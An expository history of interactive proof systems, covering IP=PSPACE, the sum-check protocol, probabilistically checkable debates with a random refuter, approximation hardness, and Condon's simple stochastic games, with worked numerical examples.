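The belief lasted until the end of 1989. Babai describes how it was overturned in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*. On 27 November Noam Nisan announced by e-mail that a judge could verify the permanent of a matrix by questioning several claimants who could not talk to one another. For a matrix of zeros and ones, the permanent is the number of ways to pair each row with a different column using only the ones. Seinosuke Toda had recently shown that counting problems of this difficulty are at least as hard as the whole polynomial hierarchy.

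Nisan's method worked despite the Fortnow–Sipser oracle, which also applied to games with several claimants. That suggested one claimant might be enough. On 13 December Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan announced a protocol with one claimant. A race to reach PSPACE began, and Babai guessed that more than a dozen people were involved. On 26 December Adi Shamir sent a message with the subject line "IP=PSPACE".

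Lund and colleagues' protocol repeatedly turns two claims into one. Suppose the claimant has stated the permanents of two n × n matrices C and D, and at least one figure is wrong. The permanent of C + x(D − C) is a polynomial in x of degree at most n, which equals the permanent of C at x = 0 and that of D at x = 1. The judge asks for this polynomial. To match both figures, the claimant must state a false polynomial, which almost certainly gives the wrong value at a random x. The judge therefore picks x at random and replaces the two claims with a single claim about the permanent of C + x(D − C). The matrices shrink as the protocol goes on, until the judge can check a 1 × 1 matrix directly. The arithmetic is modulo a prime p larger than n!, and the judge accepts a false claim with probability below n³/p. For a 10 × 10 matrix, that is less than 0.0003.

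### The sum-check protocol

Babai and Fortnow, and also Shamir, soon found a version that works directly on Boolean formulas. This version, now called the sum-check protocol, verifies how many settings of the variables make a formula true.

The first step is to turn the formula into a polynomial. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which is x + y − xy. The polynomial equals 1 at every setting that satisfies the formula and 0 at every other, so its sum over all 0/1 inputs is the number of satisfying settings. It also has values at inputs such as x = 37, which have no logical meaning, and the judge will ask about these values.

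All calculations take place in a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime. Two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most d, agree at no more than d points of the field, because their difference has at most d roots.

For example, the formula "x₁ or x₂" can be written as the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, with all arithmetic done modulo 101. Its values at the four 0/1 inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the true sum is 3. Suppose a dishonest claimant says it is 4.

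The judge asks for a polynomial in X that gives the sum over x₂ alone, with X in place of x₁. The correct polynomial is X + (X + 1 − X) = X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 + 2 = 3, so sending it would expose the lie. The claimant must instead send a polynomial whose values add up to 4, such as the constant 2. The judge then draws a random whole number r from 0 to 100. The two polynomials have the values 2 and r + 1 at r, so they agree only if r = 1. For the other 100 values of r, the claimant is committed to another false statement, about a sum with only one variable left.

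The table follows an honest claimant and a dishonest one through a play in which the random numbers are 37 and 5.

| Step | Honest, claims 3 | Dishonest, claims 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First polynomial | X + 1 | 2 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Value claimed at X = 37 | 38 | 2 |
| Second polynomial | 37 − 36Y | 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 37 + 1 = 38 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Value claimed at Y = 5 | 59 | 1 |
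| Judge's own value, 37 + 5 − 37 × 5 | 59 | 59 |
| Result | Accept | Reject |

The judge checks that each polynomial is consistent with the previous claim and that its degree is within the allowed limit. The judge uses the formula only once, to evaluate its polynomial at the random point (37, 5), and never adds up the four values.

With this strategy the dishonest claimant gets two chances to be lucky, each of 1 in 101. The total probability is 1 − (100/101)², or about 1.97%. In general, a false claim at the start of a round forces a false polynomial, and a random point hides the falsehood with probability at most d/p, where d is the degree in that variable and p is the size of the field. Adding up over n variables, a dishonest claimant wins with probability at most

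nd/p = variables × degree / field size.

For the example this gives 2 × 1/101, or 1.98%. An honest claimant always wins.

Real formulas need a larger field, because a formula with n variables can have up to 2ⁿ satisfying settings. The prime p must be larger than that, or two different counts could be equal modulo p. For a formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses, p can be a prime just above 2⁵⁰, which has 51 binary digits. Each clause adds at most 1 to the degree of any variable, so no variable has a degree above 200. The chance of accepting a false count is then at most 50 × 200/2⁵⁰, or less than one in 100 billion. The claimant's messages total about 64 kilobytes, although the sum has about 10¹⁵ terms.

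The random number must come after the polynomial. A claimant who knew in advance that r would be 37 could send 84X + 61. Modulo 101, its values at 0 and 1 are 61 and 44, which add up to 4 as required, and its value at 37 is 38, which is correct. The claimant could then tell the truth from there on and win. The coins can be made public as soon as they are tossed, so the protocol is an Arthur–Merlin game.

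A claimant can now prove that a formula has no satisfying setting by proving that its number of satisfying settings is 0. This puts coNP in IP, and by Toda's theorem the polynomial hierarchy is in IP too.

### Quantified formulas and degree reduction

To reach PSPACE, the judge must be able to check a quantified Boolean formula. "For all x" can become the product of the values at x = 0 and x = 1, since both must be true. "There exists x" can become the two values combined in the same way as for "or". The result is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. The judge can remove one quantifier per round, much as in the sum-check protocol.

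Multiplying two polynomials adds their degrees, so each quantifier can double the degree in all the variables introduced before it. After 50 quantifiers, the degree might be around 2⁵⁰. The claimant's messages would then be far too long to read, and the error bound would be useless, because different polynomials of such a high degree can agree at a great many points.

Shamir solved this by rewriting the formula. Before a variable can pass through too many "for all" quantifiers, a new variable with the same value replaces it in the rest of the formula. This at most squares the formula's length and keeps every degree low. He also used a plain sum for "there exists", which can produce numbers with exponentially many digits, so the claimant begins by naming a prime of manageable size that does not divide the final number.

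Alexander Shen later found a simpler remedy. Every positive power of x equals x at x = 0 and x = 1, so a polynomial g(x) can be replaced by (1 − x)g(0) + xg(1), which has degree at most 1 and the same values at 0 and 1. For example, x² + 2x + 1 becomes 3x + 1.

The judge has to check each replacement, because the two polynomials differ elsewhere. Suppose the claimant says that the reduced polynomial equals 31 at x = 10. The judge asks for the original polynomial, and an honest claimant sends x² + 2x + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 4, and (1 − 10) × 1 + 10 × 4 equals 31, as claimed. The judge then draws a new random x and continues with a claim about the original polynomial's value at that point. As before, a claimant whose claim is false must send a false polynomial, which is almost always wrong at the new point too.

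If the judge reduces every variable once at the start and again after each quantifier, a formula with 50 variables takes 50 rounds for the quantifiers and 1,275 for the reductions. If the formula has 200 clauses, the degrees over all these rounds add up to at most 12,500. A dishonest claimant then wins with probability at most about one in 90 billion when the prime is above 2⁵⁰.

So every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. It was already known that every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE, because polynomial memory is enough to compute the claimant's best chance of convincing the judge, as in Papadimitriou's games. According to the abstract of Shamir's *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990), his proofs need only public coins, and an honest claimant always convinces the judge.

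The wide margin, which had looked so restrictive, therefore rules out no problems in PSPACE when the number of rounds can grow with the input. Feigenbaum states the consequence for Papadimitriou's stochastic satisfiability formulas. For any ε < 1, every problem in PSPACE translates into formulas whose value is 1 if the answer is yes and less than 2 to the power −n^ε if it is no, where n is the number of variables. For 10,000 variables and ε = 1/2, the second value is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Even a rough estimate of the value would distinguish the two cases, so computing one is also PSPACE-hard.

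### Making errors spread

In *Lecture 14*, Barrington and Maciel (2000) describe the theorem in terms of opponents, saying that a judge who asks random questions can settle the same problems as a game with a clever refuter. Yet in the midpoint game, a random refuter almost never catches a lie. The random player in the sum-check protocol is no cleverer, but the claim being checked has a different form.

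A lie in the midpoint game can be confined to a single step out of 2⁵⁰, so a refuter has to know where to look. The sum-check protocol spreads the error out by requiring the claimant to state a polynomial of low degree d. If that polynomial is wrong, it agrees with the correct one at no more than d points of the field, so a judge who picks a point at random will almost certainly find an error. Later work used similar encodings for judges who read only a few bits of the transcript.

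This requires extra work from an honest claimant. To show that a formula cannot be satisfied, the claimant has to add up its polynomial at points that have no logical meaning, which is as hard as counting satisfying settings. Lund and colleagues asked whether the ability to decide if formulas are satisfiable would be enough for the claimant, and left the question open.

The method also requires a claim with a suitable algebraic form. The judge must be able to evaluate the polynomial at the final random point, and can do so because the formula is written out in full. If part of the claim depended on a black box that answers only 0/1 questions, the judge could not work out that part's value at x = 37. The Fortnow–Sipser oracle therefore does not rule out the protocol, but it still shows that random questions cannot replace a clever refuter for every claim about a black box.

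## Debates with a random debater, 1993–1997

In the sum-check protocol, the judge reads every message. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund and colleagues proved that a claimant can write any NP certificate in a form that a judge can check by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the certificate is. This result is called the PCP theorem, after "probabilistically checkable proofs". Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Lund and Peter Shor then looked for debates that a judge could check in the same way, first with two strategic debaters and then with a random refuter.

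### The rules of the debate

A debate over a statement of length n has a fixed number of rounds and a fixed number of bits per round, both polynomial in n. The claimant writes the odd rounds and the refuter writes the even ones. The judge, who knows the full statement, then tosses O(log n) coins, which is at most a fixed multiple of log n. The coins determine which bits of the debate the judge reads, and the number of bits read is at most a constant. With 3 log₂ n coins there are n³ possible outcomes, so for a 1,000-bit statement, about 30 coins give about a billion possible checks.

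In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved that such debates between two strategic players decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. If the statement is true, the claimant can make the judge accept with certainty, and if it is false, the refuter can keep the probability of acceptance to 1/2 or less.

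In a 1993 report, which appeared in a journal in 1997, Condon and colleagues replaced the refuter with a random player who picks uniformly among the legal moves. In the formal model every string of the right length is legal, so the refuter simply writes down coin tosses. A debate format decides a problem if it meets two conditions:

- if the statement is true, the claimant has a strategy with which the judge accepts with probability 1;
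- if the statement is false, the judge accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever strategy the claimant uses.

These probabilities are taken over the coin tosses of both the refuter and the judge. Debates with a random refuter still provably decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

One direction is easy. The refuter could supply the judge's coins in an extra final round, and the judge could then read the whole debate. This makes the debate an Arthur–Merlin game, so the problem it decides is in PSPACE. The other direction requires a debate for every problem in PSPACE.

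### Making a lie show up in most rounds

The proof starts from the polynomials used to prove IP = PSPACE. Every problem in PSPACE has a chain of polynomials g₁ to g_m, where m is polynomial in n. At the point x that encodes the statement, g₁ equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A claim about the value of g_i at a point reduces to two such claims about the next polynomial in the chain, and the judge can calculate g_m directly.

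In the ordinary protocol, the claimant reduces a single claim about g₁, step by step, to one about g_m. A lying claimant can succeed by breaking the rules once, replacing a false claim about one polynomial with an unrelated true claim about the next. If m = 1,000, a judge who checks one random step misses the violation 99.9% of the time.

Condon and colleagues solved this with repetition. In every round, the claimant writes out all the claims made so far about every polynomial in the chain. For each g_i on the list, the claimant also states a polynomial in one variable that is supposed to give the values of g_i along a curve through all the listed points. The refuter then writes a random number r, which picks a point on each curve and so produces one new claim about each g_i. The claimant reduces each new claim to two claims about the next polynomial and adds them to the list.

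Suppose the list contains a false claim about g_i. As in the sum-check protocol, the claimant must then state a false polynomial, which is almost certainly wrong at r. At least one of the two new claims about the next polynomial is then false. Claims never leave the list, so the lie moves one step down the chain in each round where the claimant follows the rules, even if those rounds are not consecutive.

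The claimant has 2m rounds after the opening one. A liar who follows the rules in m of them almost certainly ends up with a false claim about g_m, which the judge can detect by calculation. Otherwise the liar must break the rules in more than half of the rounds, so a judge who checks one at random has at least an even chance of picking a bad one.

### What the judge checks

The judge makes three checks:

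1. In the claimant's final round, the list must begin with the claim that g₁ equals 1 at x, and every claim about g_m must be correct.
2. In a randomly chosen round of the claimant's, all the claims must reappear in the final round and must follow from the claimant's previous round by the rules.
3. One random bit of the refuter's move between those two rounds must match a copy that the claimant made of it.

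In the 1995 debate, both players write their moves in an error-correcting code, which makes any change to a move visible in many places. A random refuter can't help the judge this way because it writes only raw coin tosses. The claimant therefore copies all the refuter's numbers into the final round, where the judge can read them together.

A copy that is wrong in at least a third of its bits fails the third check at least a third of the time. A copy with fewer errors may pass, so a liar can alter each random number slightly after seeing it. The change helps only if the number was already close to one of the few values of r for which the lie goes undetected. If the numbers come from a finite field with F elements, the chance that a random number is that close to any given value is below F^(−1/18).

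The liar can also decide during the debate which rounds to break, so the error bound has to cover all 2^(2m) choices. The bound is small enough only if each random number has somewhat more than 36m bits, or over 36,000 bits when m = 1,000. The sum-check protocol needed only 51 bits for a formula with 50 variables.

If a liar breaks more than half the rounds, the judge picks a bad round with probability at least 1/2 and then detects the violation with probability at least 1/3, so the judge rejects with probability at least 1/6. Repeating the checks seven times on the same debate, with new coins each time, reduces the probability of acceptance to at most about 28%.

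So far the judge reads a constant number of whole rounds, and each round can be very long. To reduce this to a constant number of bits, the claimant writes each move in an error-correcting code. One ingredient of the code in the 1995 paper records, for every subset of a message's bits, whether their sum is odd or even. The message 101 becomes 01011010, and 100 becomes 00001111. These messages differ in one bit of three, but their encodings differ in four bits of eight. The encodings of any two different messages of the same length differ in exactly half their bits. The length of such an encoding is exponential in the length of the message, so the 1995 paper uses it only on short pieces of a longer code based on low-degree polynomials.

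In one further round, the claimant writes a separate PCP-style proof for each outcome of the judge's coins, showing that the judge would accept the encoded debate with those coins. The judge tosses the coins and spot-checks the corresponding proof. The number of coins must be O(log n) because with n coins, the claimant would have to write 2ⁿ proofs.

A random refuter is enough for this debate because the refuter only has to pick points on curves, and almost any point exposes a lie.

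### Why close estimates are hard

Condon and colleagues used the theorem to show that several games against nature are as hard to approximate closely as to solve exactly. They began with a version of stochastic satisfiability in which the claimant tries to maximise the expected number of true clauses rather than the probability that all are true.

The theorem IP = PSPACE showed that this probability is hard to approximate, but it does not settle whether the number of satisfied clauses is also hard to approximate. When a judge reads the whole debate, the corresponding formula has many clauses, and a lie may make only one of them false. If the judge reads only a few bits, a lie has to show up in a large share of the possible checks.

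The reduction turns each bit of the debate into a variable, with coins setting the refuter's bits. For each outcome of the judge's coins, it adds a small group of clauses that all hold exactly when the judge would accept. If the statement is true, the claimant can satisfy every clause. If it is false, on average at most 1/3 of the groups hold in full, and each remaining group has at least one false clause. With s clauses per group, the expected share of true clauses is therefore at most 1 − 2/(3s).

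For illustration, suppose the judge reads three bits. Eight clauses are enough to describe any condition on three bits, so when the statement is false, the expected share of true clauses is at most 1 − 2/24 = 11/12, or about 91.7%. An algorithm whose estimates were always within 4% of the right answer could tell this from 100% and so decide any problem in PSPACE. The actual judge reads more bits, so the difference is smaller but still constant.

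The best expected share of satisfied clauses is still easy to estimate roughly. If every clause has three different variables, a claimant who sets variables by tossing coins satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. The best expected share is therefore between 87.5% and 100%, and an algorithm that always answered 93.3% would never be off by more than 7%.

### Widening the gap

The constant difference can be made much larger in other games, such as generalized geography with a random refuter, where the claimant tries to keep the game going as long as possible. Condon and colleagues build a graph in which the players' early moves set the variables of a formula. The refuter then picks a clause at random, and the claimant points to an entry in it that should be true. If the entry is true, the marker goes on to the exit. If it is false, the refuter's next move ends the game early half the time.

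When the claimant can satisfy every clause, the marker always reaches the exit. In the example with 11/12 of the clauses true on average, the probability is 11/12 + 1/24 = 23/24, and linking 1,000 copies of the graph in a row lowers it to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. If the copies have a billion points in total and lead to a single path of 10¹⁸ points, the game lasts at least 10¹⁸ moves when the original statement is true and, on average, at most about a billion when it is false.

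An estimate of the expected length that is at most 30,000 times too high or too low would distinguish these cases. This factor is roughly the number of points in the graph to the power 1/4. Longer paths bring the exponent as close to 1/2 as desired, which gives the bound in the table, where "within a factor r" means at most r times too high or too low.

| Problem | Quantity to estimate | PSPACE-hard to estimate within |
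|---|---|---|
| Stochastic satisfiability | Expected number of true clauses | some constant factor above 1 |
| Stochastic generalized geography | Expected length of the game | a factor n^c, for any c < 1/2 |
| Solitaire Mah-Jongg | Best chance of winning | a factor n^c, for some c < 1 |
| Dynamic graph reliability | Best chance of arriving | a factor 2^(n^c), for any c < 1/6 |

In dynamic graph reliability, links fail as the traveller moves. With one copy of the network, the probabilities of arrival in the two cases being compared differ by only a few percentage points. Connecting copies in series lowers both probabilities, and connecting them in parallel raises both because the traveller gets more attempts. A suitable combination brings one probability close to 1 and the other close to 0.

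In solitaire Mah-Jongg, the player removes matching pairs of exposed tiles and wins by clearing the board. The shuffled hidden tiles take the place of coin tosses. In the boards Condon and colleagues construct, satisfying more clauses lets the player uncover more hidden tiles, and winning requires finding every tile in at least one of several sets. A player who uncovers 90% of the hidden tiles has about a 12% chance of finding all of a given set of 20, compared with about 1.2% for a player who uncovers 80%.

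*Complexity and Approximability of Quantified and Stochastic Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Hunt, Marathe and Stearns, 2001) extended the result for formulas to any finite family of true-or-false constraints that can express all the others. *Matroid Bayesian Online Selection* (2024) proved it for clauses with only two entries.

*Online Stochastic Max-Weight Bipartite Matching* (Papadimitriou, Pollner and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a dispatcher who assigns taxis to passengers. The dispatcher knows the order and probability of each passenger's arrival, but must assign each one before learning who will arrive later. Estimating the best expected profit to within some constant factor is PSPACE-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm earns at least 51% of that profit.

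### Debates that need a strategic refuter

The theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE has some debate in which a random refuter is enough. It does not imply that a debate designed for a strategic refuter still works when the refuter moves at random. A debate designed for a random refuter does still work with a strategic one, because a strategic refuter does at least as well against a false statement, and a true statement wins with certainty whatever the refuter does.

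In a recent debate design, the outcome can depend heavily on the refuter. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a judge who tosses no coins, and count every bit the judge reads, including bits of the question. One debater writes out the result of every step in a computation, and the other, the refuter, points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The method extends to every problem in PSPACE, with the judge reading O(log n) bits. In a computation with 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, the judge reads 20 bits to find the step and three more to check it. But if only one step is wrong, a refuter who points at random finds it about once in a million debates.

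The 1995 debate would also fail with a random refuter. In that debate, both players record lines of play from a quantified formula as growing trees, and the judge decides for the claimant if the refuter's trees are malformed or inconsistent with one another. Random strings would almost always fail these checks, so the claimant would win nearly every time, even when the statement was false.

Condon and colleagues could not extend their hardness results to every game with a random opponent. Their proofs for geography and similar games rely on rules that limit the random player's options, for instance to the arrows leaving the current point. In generalized Hex, the players take turns claiming points anywhere on a graph, and one of them tries to connect two given points. The proofs do not apply if the opponent claims free points at random. Condon and colleagues left open whether the best chance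 of winning this version is hard to approximate, or even easy to compute exactly.

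## Condon's simple stochastic games, 1992

Anne Condon's simple stochastic games have a claimant, a refuter and a random player, and the input lists every position as a point on a graph. In *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992), Condon proved that deciding which of the two strategic players is more likely to win is in NP ∩ coNP. According to *On Strategy Improvement Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games* (2010), the model grew out of her study of Turing machines that have little memory and combine random moves with those of two opponents. With logarithmic memory, such a machine has only polynomially many states, so a graph can include them all.

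### The rules of the game

The board is a directed graph with a start vertex and two sinks, the 0-sink and the 1-sink. Every other vertex has two outgoing edges and belongs to one of three types:

- at a max vertex, the claimant chooses the edge;
- at a min vertex, the refuter chooses it;
- at an average vertex, a fair coin chooses it.

A token begins at the start vertex and moves along one edge at a time. The claimant wins if the token reaches the 1-sink, and the refuter wins if it reaches the 0-sink or never reaches a sink. The question is whether the claimant wins with probability above 1/2 when both play optimally.

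Later papers vary the details of the game. *Solving Simple Stochastic Games with Few Random Vertices* (2007), for example, lets random vertices have any number of edges, with any probabilities. Fair coins can simulate such vertices. To choose among three edges with probability 1/3 each, the random player tosses two coins, matches three of the four outcomes to the edges, and tosses both coins again if the fourth comes up.

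### A game with four vertices

The following game has one max vertex, one min vertex and two average vertices.

| Vertex | Type | Edges lead to | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | max | b or c | 3/4 |
| b | average | 1-sink or d | 3/4 |
| c | average | 1-sink or 0-sink | 1/2 |
| d | min | a or c | 1/2 |

The token can go from a to b, on to d and back to a, so there is no last move from which to work backwards. But each value still depends on its neighbours in the usual way, as a maximum, minimum or average. This gives four local equations:

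- a = max(b, c)
- b = (1 + d)/2
- c = (1 + 0)/2
- d = min(a, c)

The values in the table satisfy the equations, since max(3/4, 1/2) = 3/4, (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4, and min(3/4, 1/2) = 1/2. No other numbers between 0 and 1 do. Since d is at least 0, b is at least 1/2, and so is a. Then d = min(a, 1/2) = 1/2, which makes both b and a equal to 3/4. The answer to Condon's question is therefore yes if the game starts at a or b, and no if it starts at c or d, where the value is exactly 1/2 and the question requires more than 1/2.

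Each player makes one decision, so all the combinations are easy to compare. The table gives the claimant's probability of winning from a.

| | Refuter moves from d to a | Refuter moves from d to c |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant moves from a to b | 1 | 3/4 |
| Claimant moves from a to c | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the top left combination, the token goes round the loop until the coin at b sends it to the 1-sink, which eventually happens with probability 1. The refuter does better by leaving the loop and accepting an even chance at c. The claimant can guarantee 3/4 by moving to b, and the refuter can hold the claimant to 3/4 by moving to c.

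### Positional strategies are enough

The comparison leaves out strategies that depend on the history of play. For example, the refuter could move to a on the first visit to d and to c on the second. It is easier to prove that such strategies never help by starting with a slightly different game, in which the random player ends the game with a small probability β before every move. If the game ends this way, the refuter wins. This chance of stopping comes from Shapley's model.

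A list assigns each vertex a number between 0 and 1, with 0 and 1 at the sinks. An update replaces the number at every other vertex with the maximum, minimum or average of its two successors' numbers, according to the vertex's type, multiplied by 1 − β. If two lists differ by at most δ at every vertex, the updated lists differ by at most (1 − β)δ. With β = 1/10, a hundred updates bring any two lists to within 0.00003 of each other at every vertex. Repeated updates therefore lead from every list to the same limit, the only list that an update leaves unchanged.

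Suppose the claimant always moves to the successor with the larger number in this final list, and a game that has ended early counts as 0. The expected number at the token's position then never falls, because it stays the same at max and average vertices and the refuter can't lower it at min vertices. Play ends with probability 1, and the final number is 1 if the claimant has won and 0 otherwise, so the claimant wins with probability at least the number at the start. By the same argument, a refuter who always moves to the successor with the smaller number holds the claimant to that probability. The numbers are therefore the values of the game, and both strategies are positional.

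The last step is to let β shrink to 0. There are only finitely many positional strategies, so some pair of them is optimal for an infinite sequence of values of β that tends to 0. Along this sequence, the game's value rises towards a limit L. In the original game, the claimant's strategy wins with probability at least L, because removing the risk of an early end can only help the claimant.

The refuter's strategy keeps the claimant's probability of winning to at most L. If some reply did better, its probability of winning within some fixed number of moves would already exceed L. For small enough β, the probability of an early end within that many moves would be less than the excess, so the reply would also win with probability greater than L in the game with early endings. The refuter's strategy rules this out in that game.

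*Solving simple stochastic games with few coin toss positions* (Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen, 2011) instead derives the result from the general theorem of Liggett and Lippman, who repaired Gillette's proof.

A claimant who knows the values of the original game may still not know how to play. Suppose two max vertices each have an edge to the other and an edge to the 1-sink. Both have value 1, so moving to the other vertex looks as good as moving to the sink. But a claimant who keeps moving between them never reaches the sink, and so loses. For the claimant, always picking the better successor is guaranteed to be optimal only if the game is sure to end, though Dieckelmann (2007), in *The Complexity of Simple Stochastic Games*, writes that it is always optimal.

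### Making every game stop

Endless play can also give the local equations more than one solution. Suppose a max vertex x has one edge to itself and another to c, which has value 1/2. The equation is x = max(x, 1/2), and every number from 1/2 to 1 satisfies it. The correct value is 1/2, since staying at x forever loses. Someone trying to prove that the claimant is the favourite could write down 0.9, and checking the equations would not reveal the error.

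In a stopping game, the token reaches a sink with probability 1 from every vertex, whatever positional strategies the players use. The four-vertex game is a stopping game because its only loop passes through the coin at b. The game with x is not, but Condon showed how to turn any game into a stopping game using only fair coins.

Her method replaces each edge from i to j with a chain of m average vertices. At each vertex in the chain, heads sends the token to j and tails sends it to the next vertex. Tails at the last vertex sends it to the 0-sink. The token reaches j unless all m tosses are tails, so on each edge the claimant now loses at once with probability β = 2^−m. If c is an average vertex with edges to the two sinks, its value becomes (1 − β)/2. The equation at x is then x = max((1 − β)x, (1 − β)²/2), and its only solution is (1 − β)²/2.

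This lowers the value very little. Take a game with n vertices besides the sinks and fix a positional strategy for each player. From any vertex that still has a path to a sink, the shortest such path has at most n edges, and the token follows it with probability at least 2^−n. The token therefore makes at most n2ⁿ moves on average before it reaches a sink or enters a region with no way out, where the claimant has already lost. This means the change adds at most n2ⁿ × 2^−m to the claimant's probability of losing. Since this bound holds for every pair of strategies, it also holds for the value.

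For a game with ten vertices, chains of 40 coins add 800 vertices and lower the value by less than one in 100 million. In general, for a game with n vertices, chains of 4n coins add 8n² vertices. Condon's own bound, as Dieckelmann restates it, requires somewhat longer chains, but the size of the new game still grows only with the square of n.

### How close a value can be to one half

Values are fractions with denominators of limited size, so a value other than 1/2 can't be arbitrarily close to it. Otherwise, even a tiny drop could bring a value from just above 1/2 to just below it.

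Once both players have fixed positional strategies, every move from a max or min vertex is determined, so a computer can skip these vertices. It can also set aside the vertices with no remaining path to a sink, which have value 0. If an average vertex x leads to y and z, their values satisfy 2x − y − z = 0, with 0 or 1 substituted for the value of a sink. There is one equation for each of the remaining average vertices, of which there are at most r. By Cramer's rule, a standard formula for solving linear equations, each value is a fraction whose denominator is the determinant of the coefficients. The absolute values of the coefficients in each equation sum to at most 4, so the determinant is at most 4^r.

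In the four-vertex game with optimal play, the equations are 2b − c = 1 and 2c = 1. The determinant is 2 × 2 − (−1) × 0 = 4, and the solution is b = 3/4 and c = 2/4. The bound for this game is 4² = 16. Condon stated the bound as 4ⁿ, where n is the total number of vertices, but Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen cite a later observation that her proof gives 4^r.

A fraction above 1/2 with a denominator of at most 4ⁿ exceeds 1/2 by at least 1/(2 × 4ⁿ). For ten vertices this is about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 50 times the largest drop that chains of 40 coins can cause. A value above 1/2 therefore stays above 1/2, and since the extra coins never help the claimant, a value of at most 1/2 stays at most 1/2. Chains of length 4n are long enough for every game with at least three vertices, so the stopping version gives the same answer as the original.

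### Why a stopping game has only one solution

The values of a game always satisfy its local equations, and in a stopping game they are the only solution. In the lecture notes *Simple Stochastic Games*, Srivathsan gives a short proof based on a suggestion from Rohan Goyal.

Suppose there were two solutions, v and w, with v larger than w somewhere. Consider the set of vertices where v − w is largest. For an average vertex in this set, the difference is the average of the differences at its two successors. Neither of those can exceed the maximum, so both successors are in the set too.

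At a max vertex in the set, let the claimant move to the successor with the higher v. This keeps v the same and can't increase w, so the difference doesn't shrink and the token stays in the set. At a min vertex, let the refuter move to the successor with the lower w, which keeps w the same and can't reduce v. With these two positional strategies, the token never leaves the set. The sinks are outside the set because v and w agree there, so the token would never reach a sink, which is impossible in a stopping game.

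### One certificate for both answers

The list of values is therefore a certificate for the yes-or-no question. Given a graph and a list of numbers, a computer builds the stopping version and checks that the numbers satisfy its local equations. If they do, the answer is yes when the start vertex's number is above 1/2, and no otherwise. A false list always violates some equation, so no list can prove the wrong answer.

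To show that the claimant is the favourite from d in the four-vertex game, someone would have to assign d a number above 1/2, such as 0.6. Since d = min(a, c), the number at c would also have to be at least 0.6. But the coin at c leads directly to the two sinks, so the number there must be 1/2 to satisfy its equation.

The list is also short. The certificate can omit the chains, because each one multiplies the value at its end by 1 − β. For ten vertices and chains of 40 coins, the determinant argument gives denominators of at most 2⁴²⁰, so all ten fractions fit into about a kilobyte. In general the length grows polynomially with n, which puts the problem in NP ∩ coNP. Dieckelmann concludes that Condon's problem is very unlikely to be NP-complete. If it were, every problem in NP would also have short certificates for its "no" answers.

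Because only one list of values is correct, the result can be strengthened slightly, to membership in UP ∩ coUP. UP is the class of problems in NP with a checking procedure that accepts exactly one certificate when the answer is yes and none when it is no. coUP is the same class with yes and no swapped. The value list meets both conditions if the checker accepts only fractions in lowest terms, which rules out writing 3/4 as 6/8. Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Equations with Min and Max Operators*, credit this result to a 2011 paper by Chatterjee and Fijalkow.

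A positional strategy that wins more than half the time for the claimant is also a certificate for a yes answer, but there may be several such strategies. If the four-vertex game starts at b, either move at a guarantees the claimant a 3/4 chance of winning, because the refuter will move from d to c, or to a if a leads to c.

Chatterjee and colleagues also studied equations that no longer describe a game because their coefficients may be negative or add up to more than 1. They found that a version of the stopping condition still guarantees a single solution and keeps the problem in UP ∩ coUP, but other familiar properties fail. Their example is x₁ = max(x₂, x₃), x₂ = 1 − x₃ and x₃ = 0.5x₃ + 0.2. Raising 0.2 to 0.25 lowers x₁ from 0.6 to 0.5, whereas in a game, improving the claimant's odds at one vertex never lowers the value at another.

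Chatterjee and colleagues showed that the problem becomes NP-complete if the stopping condition is dropped and non-negative coefficients of any size are allowed, even with only minima or only maxima. The equations can then have many solutions, which they used to encode the problem of dividing a set of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums.

### From yes or no to the exact value

An algorithm for the yes-or-no question would also be enough to find the value itself, using a binary search described in *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility* (2024). To test whether the value v exceeds a number p other than 1/2, one can add a new start vertex with a coin that leads either to the old start or to a lottery that the claimant wins with probability 1 − p. The new game has value (v + 1 − p)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when v is above p. The side lottery in Papadimitriou's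 hardness proof works in much the same way.

For example, let the game start at a and let p = 5/8. The lottery must then be won with probability 3/8, which takes three coin flips. The value of the new game is (3/4 + 3/8)/2 = 9/16, so the answer is yes and the next question can use a larger p.

Each answer halves the range in which v can lie. After 40 questions about a ten-vertex game, the range has length 2⁻⁴⁰. Two different fractions with denominators of at most 4¹⁰ = 2²⁰ differ by more than that, so only one candidate remains. Repeating the search from every vertex gives every vertex's value. In a stopping game, both players can then find optimal strategies by comparing the values of each vertex's successors.

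### Leaving out one type of vertex

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the full game, but such algorithms exist when the graph lacks any one of the three vertex types.

Without average vertices, the game involves no chance, and every value is 0 or 1. A computer can find these values by marking the 1-sink and working backwards. It marks a max vertex once at least one of its successors is marked, and a min vertex once both are. When it can't add any more marks, the marked vertices are those from which the claimant can force a win. From an unmarked max vertex, every move leads to another unmarked vertex, and from an unmarked min vertex, the refuter can choose a move that does, so the refuter can keep the token from ever reaching the 1-sink.

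Suppose the claimant replaces the coin at c in the four-vertex game and the refuter replaces the coin at b. The computer first marks c, because it has an edge to the 1-sink, and then a, because it has an edge to c. Both successors of d are now marked, so the computer marks d and finally b, which means the claimant wins from all four vertices. The method looks at each edge only a few times, so its running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

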